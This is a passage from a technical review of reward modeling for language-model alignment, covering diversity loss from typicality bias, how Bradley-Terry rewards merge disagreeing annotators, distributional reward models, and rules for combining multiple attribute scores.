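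Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

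A simpler way to measure variety is to count how often the same idea recurs. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. In the original researchers' data, the figure was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so answers to other requests would probably vary more. Nobody has measured how often people would choose the river, which has been a common metaphor since antiquity. The models may be reproducing a human habit, but a user who asks for something original will still be disappointed.

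### How a preference for familiar text narrows a policy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for the narrowing in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so annotators may favor a typical answer over an equally good but unusual one. The researchers call this *typicality bias*. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the starting policy, and write the learned reward as

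$$r=u+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here *u* is the answer's real value, and α is the strength of the bias. As explained at the start, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. The bias therefore contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\lambda)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\lambda}$. Multiplying this by the starting probability gives

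$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\;e^{u/\lambda}.$$

If several answers have the same real value, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1. Suppose three equally good story openings start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice λ, which makes the power 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two stories open differently falls from 62% to 36%.

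The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers with the same correctness rating. Annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. At 0.57, an answer whose tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable as the other's is rated more helpful about 57% of the time. In several other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs.

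These results don't prove that annotators were biased, because a typical answer may also be clearer or more coherent than a less typical one with the same correctness rating. HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, so some pairs with equal ratings probably weren't equally correct.

The estimates also give little indication of how much variety is lost, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α is about 0.57/200, or 0.003. The power would then be only 1.03 with λ at 0.1, and about 1.3 with λ at 0.01. A power near 3 would require, for example, a 15-token joke and a λ of 0.02. The derivation gives a convincing reason to expect less variety, but the effect may be small for long stories.

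Other causes clearly matter too. The researchers found that the variety of poems from one family of models, Tulu 3, fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss occurred before the model had learned from any preference labels. Training on examples does not always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model with either too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

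### Remedies and what they cost

**Expert labels** make the reward reflect experts' taste, but they don't restore variety, because experts, like other raters, judge answers without seeing everything else the policy writes. They are also expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs, and three writers ranked each set, so each set cost $30. At that price, 10,000 sets would cost $300,000. The resulting writing may also disappoint lay readers, because the expert-trained reward model couldn't predict their votes.

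**Rewards computed over a set of answers** address variety directly. The developer samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one a bonus for differing from the others. Suppose the policy writes four metaphors, of which two use a river, one uses a thief and one makes no sense. The sensible metaphors each have a quality of 0.8, and the nonsensical one has 0.6. Each answer's bonus is a weight *w* times the share of the other three answers that use a different idea.

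| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Reward, *w* = 0.3 | Reward, *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River (each) | 0.8 | 2/3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Thief | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Nonsense | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The smaller weight favors the thief and still penalizes nonsense, but with the larger weight, nonsense beats a competent river metaphor. Considering rarity only among good answers can prevent this. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a method called DivPO does so when it selects training pairs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains the policy with special tokens that each call for a different kind of answer.

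Ismayilzada and colleagues built originality into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They multiply the loss for each pair by

$$w_d\,d+w_n\,n+w_s\,s+w_q\,q,$$

where *d*, *n*, *s* and *q* score the preferred answer's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. Diversity is the answer's average distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns most from unusual answers that people liked. These are answers in the training data, however, and the formula takes no account of what the policy itself has started to repeat.

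Training for one of these properties raised it with little loss of quality. Adding the quality score improved quality but weakened the targeted property. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people found the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse. More seriously, the researchers noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts, possibly in part because the training data included tests of malevolent creativity.

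Surprise is the riskiest of the four scores because the method measures it by how improbable the text is, and gibberish is very improbable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), both techniques for making a model's stories less predictable failed a quality standard set in advance because they produced too many broken stories.

**Personal reward models** learn a separate score for each reader. If half of all readers love a bleak ending and half hate it, a shared reward model learns to score bleak endings about the same as others, whereas personal models could give each group what it likes. The main drawback is the amount of data required. A developer needs about 100 comparisons from one person to distinguish a 60% preference for bleak endings from no preference, and those comparisons cover only that feature. Personal models could increase variety across readers but not for any one reader. Each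 score still rates one answer at a time, so a reader who likes bleak endings might never see another kind.

**Prompting for several answers** needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers, each with an estimated probability, instead of requesting one answer five times. In their tests of creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

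| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list rather than from requesting probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports something similar for simple questions with many right answers. GPT-4o, allowed up to 100 answers, covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only to list them all and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

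Asking for five answers lowered their quality, especially with smaller models. Some larger models even improved when they reasoned first or gave their answers over several turns. A language model judged the quality, so readers might disagree. Rewording the prompt is even easier. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

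Someone also has to choose among the five answers. If the developer leaves that choice to a reward model with a typicality bias, the model will tend to pick the most familiar answer.

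## Letting annotators do the weighing: what one overall preference records

The simplest way to handle several attributes is to let annotators weigh them. They read two answers and record a single label for which is better overall. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that choosing between two answers takes far less effort than describing an ideal one. The developer needs no formula for combining attributes, and annotators can adapt the weighting to the prompt, for example by insisting on accurate history in a school essay but not in a fantasy story.

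An overall preference label doesn't record how the annotator weighed each quality. Suppose one story about the Great Fire is vivid but gets a date wrong, and another is accurate but dull. An annotator who picks the vivid one may value storytelling more than truth, or may have missed the error.

A developer can partly recover the average weights annotators used afterwards. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* analyzed six datasets and found that 5 to 10 simple concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each. One concept was whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers, which few developers would list as a goal. Factual errors, as described earlier, have a low weight in overall scores. But these averages don't show whether annotators agree.

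### How a Bradley-Terry model merges different people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Since the reward model gives each answer a single score, it has to merge everyone's preferences, whether or not the developer has thought about how.

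They prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. Voting theorists call this the *Borda count*. The reason is that training settles when, for every answer *a*, the wins that the model predicts match the wins in the data:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b).$$

A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must get the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

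Suppose 60% of annotators care most about vividness and rank story A over B over C. The other 40% care most about accuracy and rank B over C over A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, yet the fitted model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although only 40% would. B scores higher because every annotator prefers it to C, while 40% put A last.

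The result also depends on which other answers the developer included. Without C, A would score higher than B. A would also score higher than B if the data included three near copies of A that annotators couldn't tell apart, because A's average win rate would then be 54% and B's 52%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and correct it by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. Near copies are likely because policies tend to produce similar answers.

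Annotators can exploit the same dependence. If the 60% who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would rank first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who vote on a public website might.

A comparison also leaves out how strongly a person prefers one answer to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many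 are collected.

### Two requirements that a fitted reward can break

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two requirements from voting theory:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must do so.

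The fitted scores for A, B and C break the second requirement, because majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C.

Ge and colleagues assume that each answer has a fixed list of features, that each annotator ranks all the answers by a personal weighted sum of those features, and that the learned reward must also be a weighted sum. Under these assumptions, they prove that the Bradley-Terry model, and any method that minimizes a loss from a broad family of convex functions, can violate both requirements.

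A simplified version of their proof uses three answers with two features, length and accuracy. The long answer has values of 2 and 1, the medium one 1 and 1, and the short one 0 and 0. Sixty percent of annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, so they rank the answers from longest to shortest. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank them in reverse. Annotators therefore split 60 to 40 in favor of the longer answer in every pair. The Bradley-Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of zero, because length alone explains the votes.

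Suppose another answer is 0.1 shorter than the short one and 0.05 more accurate. Everyone prefers it, the majority for its accuracy and the minority for its brevity, but the fitted reward ranks it below the short answer. Adding this unanimous comparison to the training data doesn't correct the ranking if the two answers are similar enough, because the comparison then has too little influence on the weights.

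The Pareto failure depends on the features being fixed. If the model could give any answer any score, it would rank answers by Borda count, which always respects unanimous preferences. The proof may overstate the practical danger, because developers usually train the whole language model, so its features can change. But any reward model that generalizes from one answer to another could fail to reflect a small, unanimous preference in a similar way.

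Ge and colleagues first try a loss that counts only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. This restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They then propose a rule that satisfies both:

1. Exclude every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
2. Count how many rivals each answer beats by majority.
3. Among the answers that the reward model can rank first, choose the one with the highest count. Fill the remaining places in the same way.

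The rule requires knowing the majority view on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since introduced a practical algorithm that breaks both requirements less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, on synthetic and real data. Fewer violations don't necessarily mean people will prefer the resulting policy.

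*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests replacing the single winner with a *maximal lottery*, a random mix of answers that no other mix beats by majority. In the example above, it would choose A every time. It also works when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

### The case for averaging

B may well be the right choice for a chatbot that everyone shares. If the 60% like A only slightly more than B and the 40% strongly dislike A, B satisfies people more on average, and majority rule picks the worse answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. Careless slips may meet this condition, but a disagreement about one particular answer does not.

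The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of utilities would. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but it limits the influence of a small group with fanatical views.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how bad the result can be if each person's own choices are noisy and follow a Bradley-Terry model. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the best answer's average utility is at most

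$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. The limit is about 1.7 when β is 2, but 25 when β is 10. Inconsistent choices help because people are more consistent when they care more, so their win rates contain some information about strength. If people always chose the answer they liked more, there would be no limit.

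Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defense in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* by showing that RLHF respects majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key assumption is that one person labels each pair. Every recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer that beats all its rivals must have the highest average win rate. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single person, so the guarantee covers the collected labels and provides little assurance about the population, especially since a reward model pools labels from similar pairs.

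### Predicting a distribution of rewards

How much this matters depends on how often people really disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from two datasets before any filtering. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. In samples of these pairs, the paper attributed 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones at least partly to length, and only 14% and 24% to errors in the answers. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste or an ambiguous prompt, so better fact-checking wouldn't remove it.

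A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement between annotators only by giving two answers similar scores, and it doesn't do this reliably. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the score gap separates disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was just as accurate at choosing the preferred answer. A model that predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

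Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown one use for such predictions. In part of the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the rest they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no label showing which criterion applied. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

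| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its lowest 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

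The improvement came from scoring each answer by a pessimistic estimate, which penalizes answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself.

This caution is less suitable for creativity. A bleak ending that divides readers would lose to one that everybody finds acceptable, even if the two had the same average score. A developer could use the predicted variance to find divisive stories without penalizing them.

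The reward model in Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts a distribution for each attribute and then combines them. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. ArmoRM, which also learns from attribute ratings but predicts single numbers, scored 90.8, so predicting distributions probably contributed little to this gain. However, policies trained with a cautious version of the reward produced fewer extremely bad answers.

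Comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the variance. If a model doubles every mean and every standard deviation, its predicted preferences stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a coarse label to each answer (bad, normal or good). Suppose the boundaries between these labels are at 0 and 1. If 84% of people rate an answer above the lower boundary and 50% above the upper one, a normal distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 to match. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

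With these labels, RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model to as much as 82.1% with MultiPref as training data, and from 79.4% to as much as 83.8% with HelpSteer3. Without them, the mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley-Terry. However, the coarse labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models, so some of the gain may come from the information about quality that those models added, rather than from handling disagreement better.

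Newer models drop the assumption that opinions cluster around one value. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) generates many possible scores for an answer, which can form several clusters. The clusters became more pronounced on answers that divided human raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions, weighted so that the share favoring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For stories A, B and C, one function with 60% of the weight and another with 40% would reproduce every win rate in the table. The developer can then see where the functions rank answers differently, but has to decide how to handle those cases.

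### Wider margins where people agree

A developer who needs a single score can still make the gaps reflect agreement. Padmakumar and colleagues change the Bradley-Terry loss to

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}},$$

where the margin *m* is 1 if all judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. A 9–1 vote gives a margin of 0.8 and a 6–4 vote a margin of 0.2, so training pushes the scores further apart when there is more agreement.

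Collecting ten human votes per pair would be expensive, so the researchers sampled ten judgments from a Llama 3 model. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated human preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test had only 150 pairs, and the human figures were three annotators' estimates of how ten people would vote. Also, sampling one model ten times measures that model's uncertainty, which may be only weakly related to differences between people.

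### Asking annotators for their reasons

Two annotators may choose the same story, one for its accuracy and the other for its style. Written reasons would show this difference. NVIDIA trained a model to write a justification before choosing an answer, but this didn't help, as described earlier. More recent methods check whether the model's justification matches the human one.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study reward models that write a critique before choosing between two options. With only two options, such a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. In tests on HelpSteer3, roughly 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models of the time. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the critique also made the same main points as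 the human annotator's. Models trained this way chose more accurately than models trained only on the choices. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus where critiques were missing.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned HelpSteer3's written reasons into checklists and also reports consistent gains. But models rewarded only for their reasoning learned to make choices that contradicted that reasoning, so the final choice still needs its own reward.

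Some of the largest measured gains from adding reasons come from control tasks, where people judge behavior instead of text. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a reward model with reasons for only a quarter of its training pairs was 78.3% accurate on an unfamiliar task, compared with 54.0% for a Bradley-Terry model without reasons. But *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a simpler change may sometimes help as much. Adding reasons raised the policy's score in blind human comparisons from 33.1% to 65.4%, while adding a regularization term instead raised it to 68.3%, and using both raised it to 67.2%.

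### A test for when one label is enough

A developer can run a small pilot before paying for a full dataset:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts from the intended use, with at least three answers to each. Have ten or more people compare every pair. They should be as varied as the users, since a small, similar group can hide the problem. In the control tasks of *PrefMoE* (2026), a single shared model did about as well as one with specialized parts when there were 10 fairly similar annotators, but fell well behind with 100.
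2. Ask everyone to judge some of the pairs again a few weeks later. If people share the same preferences and only make random slips, they will agree with each other as often as they agree with their own earlier choices. If they repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, their preferences differ.
3. For each prompt, check whether the answer with the highest average win rate is also the one that beats every rival by majority. Judge this across all prompts, because ten votes say little about one pair. Even if people chose at random, one answer would get at least six of the ten votes 75% of the time.
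4. List any attributes that the product must have even if annotators would trade them away.

One overall label is enough if the list in step 4 is empty and annotators agree with each other about as often as with themselves. It may also be enough if their preferences differ but the two winners in step 3 usually match. A tool that suggests friendlier wording for emails might pass. A coding assistant would fail at step 4, because readability can't make up for code that doesn't run. A story generator could have an empty list and still fail at steps 2 and 3. The developer should then keep each annotator's labels separate instead of merging them into one score.

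## Combining separate scores into one reward

A developer who scores each attribute separately still has to give the training algorithm a single number. When no answer is best on every attribute, the combining rule determines which one training favors. Suppose that a reward model scores three answers to the same question from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
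| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Answer A covers everything the user asked about but gets much of it wrong. Answer C is accurate but leaves out most of what the user needs. Answer B is mediocre in both coverage and accuracy.

### Fixed weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score $s_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$r=\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for truthfulness, A scores 0.69, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.41. Swapping the weights puts C first, but no weights put B first. If helpfulness has weight *w* and truthfulness has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 0.2 + 0.7*w* and C scores 0.9 − 0.7*w*. These two scores always add up to 1.1, so the higher one is at least 0.55, while B always scores 0.5.

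This isn't necessarily a fault, because a policy that answers like A half the time and like C the other half averages 0.55 on both attributes, which beats B. But each user reads only one answer, which will be either unreliable or unhelpful. If B had scored 0.6 on both attributes, it would come first for any *w* between 0.43 and 0.57.

*HelpSteer2* gives the weights for two NVIDIA reward models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. The last two columns of the table show the spread of people's ratings on each attribute, and that spread multiplied by the 70B model's weight.

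| Attribute | Weight, 70B | Weight, 340B | Standard deviation | 70B weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

(The paper prints the 340B model's weight for helpfulness as "0, 3", evidently a misprint for 0.3.)

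Because verbosity has a negative weight, a wordier answer needs higher scores on other attributes to earn the same reward. Under the 70B weights, two extra points of verbosity lower the reward by 0.8, as much as losing one point of correctness. The positive weight on complexity can more than offset this penalty, since an answer that scores one point higher on both verbosity and complexity gains 0.15.

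NVIDIA's researchers found these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that such a search risks leaking the test into the model. Five weights can't store the answers to RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons, so the leak is probably small. A more serious problem is that the weights are tuned to the benchmark's mix of tasks, and nobody asked users how much correctness they would trade for brevity.

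NVIDIA dropped the complexity and verbosity scores and used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a policy on the reward 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Although correctness had the largest weight, the policy's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test. Raising a weight only increases the influence of the reward model's predicted score, which may not measure what the developer wants.

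According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models that predict attribute ratings capture finer differences between similar answers than models trained on comparisons.

### Why the spread of each score matters

An attribute's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how much its score varies. Suppose the developer had scored helpfulness from 0 to 10 but truthfulness from 0 to 1. With equal weights, A would score 9.2, B 5.5 and C 2.9. The ranking would follow helpfulness alone, although the developer meant the attributes to count equally.

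Putting every attribute on the same scale doesn't fully solve this. HelpSteer2 rated all its attributes on one scale, but coherence ratings vary much less than correctness ratings. In the 70B model, correctness has 1.8 times the weight of coherence but about 3.5 times the influence, going by the last column of the table.

The usual remedy is to standardize each score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. But if three answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for truthfulness, the differences may be noise, and standardizing over only those answers makes them count as much as if the scores had ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A developer can reduce this risk by computing the standard deviation over a large dataset. NVIDIA standardized its combined reward this way, using the answers in HelpSteer2.

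### Minimums, floors and Llama 2's switch

Several other rules rank answer B first. The table shows their results for the example, with the required truthfulness set to 0.4 for the floor and the switch.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (0.5 each) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Minimum: the lower of the two scores | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Floor: helpfulness if the answer is truthful enough, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
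| Switch: helpfulness if the answer is truthful enough, otherwise truthfulness | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Using the lowest score as the reward is appropriate when a strength in one attribute can't make up for a weakness in another. But it gives no credit for improving the stronger attribute, so an answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 earns no more than one with 0.5 on both. It also requires comparable scales. If 0.5 is a poor score for truthfulness but a good one for helpfulness, taking the lower number makes little sense.

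A floor avoids that comparison, because the developer only has to decide how much truthfulness is enough. The coding benchmark FrontierCode uses floors, giving zero to any solution that fails a blocker. The instructions for the Great Fire story also used one, ranking inaccurate history last. The drawback is that the reward drops suddenly at the threshold. Answers with a truthfulness of 0.39 and 0.05 earn the same reward, so a policy whose answers all fall below the floor gets no signal to improve. A small error in the score can also move an answer across the threshold. The choice of floor matters a great deal too, since at 0.55, B would fail and C would win.

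Meta used a switch for Llama 2 (2023), with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness:

$$r=\begin{cases} s_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is marked as a safety prompt or } s_{\text{safety}}<0.15,\\ s_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For most prompts, safety doesn't affect the reward once an answer is safe enough. For prompts that Meta marked as likely to draw out unsafe answers, only safety determines the reward. If the developer applied this rule to truthfulness instead of safety, all three answers would score above the low threshold of 0.15, so A would get the highest reward on an ordinary prompt and C on a marked one.

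Unlike a floor, the switch still separates answers below the threshold, because a safety score of 0.10 gets a higher reward than one of 0.05. But it can also rank a less safe answer above a safer one. On an ordinary prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

### Log-sigmoid transforms

A log-sigmoid transform gives a smoother version of the same preference for balanced answers. The developer chooses a reference score $r_{\text{ref},i}$ for each attribute, such as the score of a typical good answer, and adds up

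$$\sum_i \ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_{\text{ref},i})}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fraction is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference on attribute *i*. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total measures how likely the answer is to beat the reference on every attribute, assuming the attributes are independent.

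Suppose the numbers for A, B and C are these probabilities. Their products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18, so B ranks first. If the developer instead added the untransformed Bradley-Terry scores, measured relative to the reference, A and C would each get 0.81 and B 0.

The two rules differ because they value further improvement differently. Consider two ways to improve answer A, each of which raises one probability by 0.09:

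| Improvement to A | Gain in untransformed score | Gain after the transform |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| Truthfulness from 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

With the transform, the policy gets more reward for fixing a weakness than for perfecting what it already does well, the reverse of what happens without it. The transform also limits how much the policy can gain by pushing one score to an extreme, where the reward model is least reliable. It does not limit the penalty for a low score, so an answer that almost certainly loses on one attribute gets a very negative reward, much as it would if that attribute had a minimum required score.

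### ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights

Fixed weights treat a medical question and a request for a limerick alike. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed the reward model ArmoRM to adjust the weights to each prompt. It produces a reward in four steps:

1. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the answer, and a final layer predicts 19 scores.
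2. A correction removes the influence of length from the scores.
3. A small neural network, the *gating layer*, reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

The 19 objectives come from eight datasets with different scales, so the researchers first converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. They kept similar objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had rated them under different instructions. No answer had ratings for all 19 objectives, and the researchers ignored the missing ratings during training.

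To learn the weights, the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the gating layer with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. The people and language models that labeled those datasets therefore indirectly determined the weights. For example, the gating layer could learn to give truthfulness more weight in medical questions if the labels reflected that priority, even though nobody specified it.

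The length correction is necessary because most of the objectives rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel that out. Wang and colleagues replace each score with

$$s_i' = s_i-\lambda_i s_{\text{verbosity}},$$

and choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose that $\lambda_i$ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 drops to 0.53, while a short one with 0.7 and 0.3 drops only to 0.61 and now ranks higher. The correction can't tell padding from useful detail, so it also penalizes answers that are long for a good reason. And it removes the correlation only in UltraFeedback, so a policy that writes differently could still gain from length.

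ArmoRM's lead over a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, mentioned earlier, doesn't show how much prompt-dependent weights help. Li and colleagues tested this for safety, using ten scores from a single model. A gating layer, which adapts the weights to the prompt, reached 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Prompt-dependent weights barely helped there, but they might help more across a wider range of tasks.

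Prompt-dependent weights don't put answer B first either, because the rule for any single prompt is still a weighted sum. The gating layer might give truthfulness a weight of 0.8 for a medical question, which puts C first, and 0.2 for a brainstorming request, which puts A first.

The gating layer also can't weight an attribute that nobody scored. ArmoRM's objectives include truthfulness and honesty, but not creativity. Five concern code, including its style and readability, but none measures whether the code runs.

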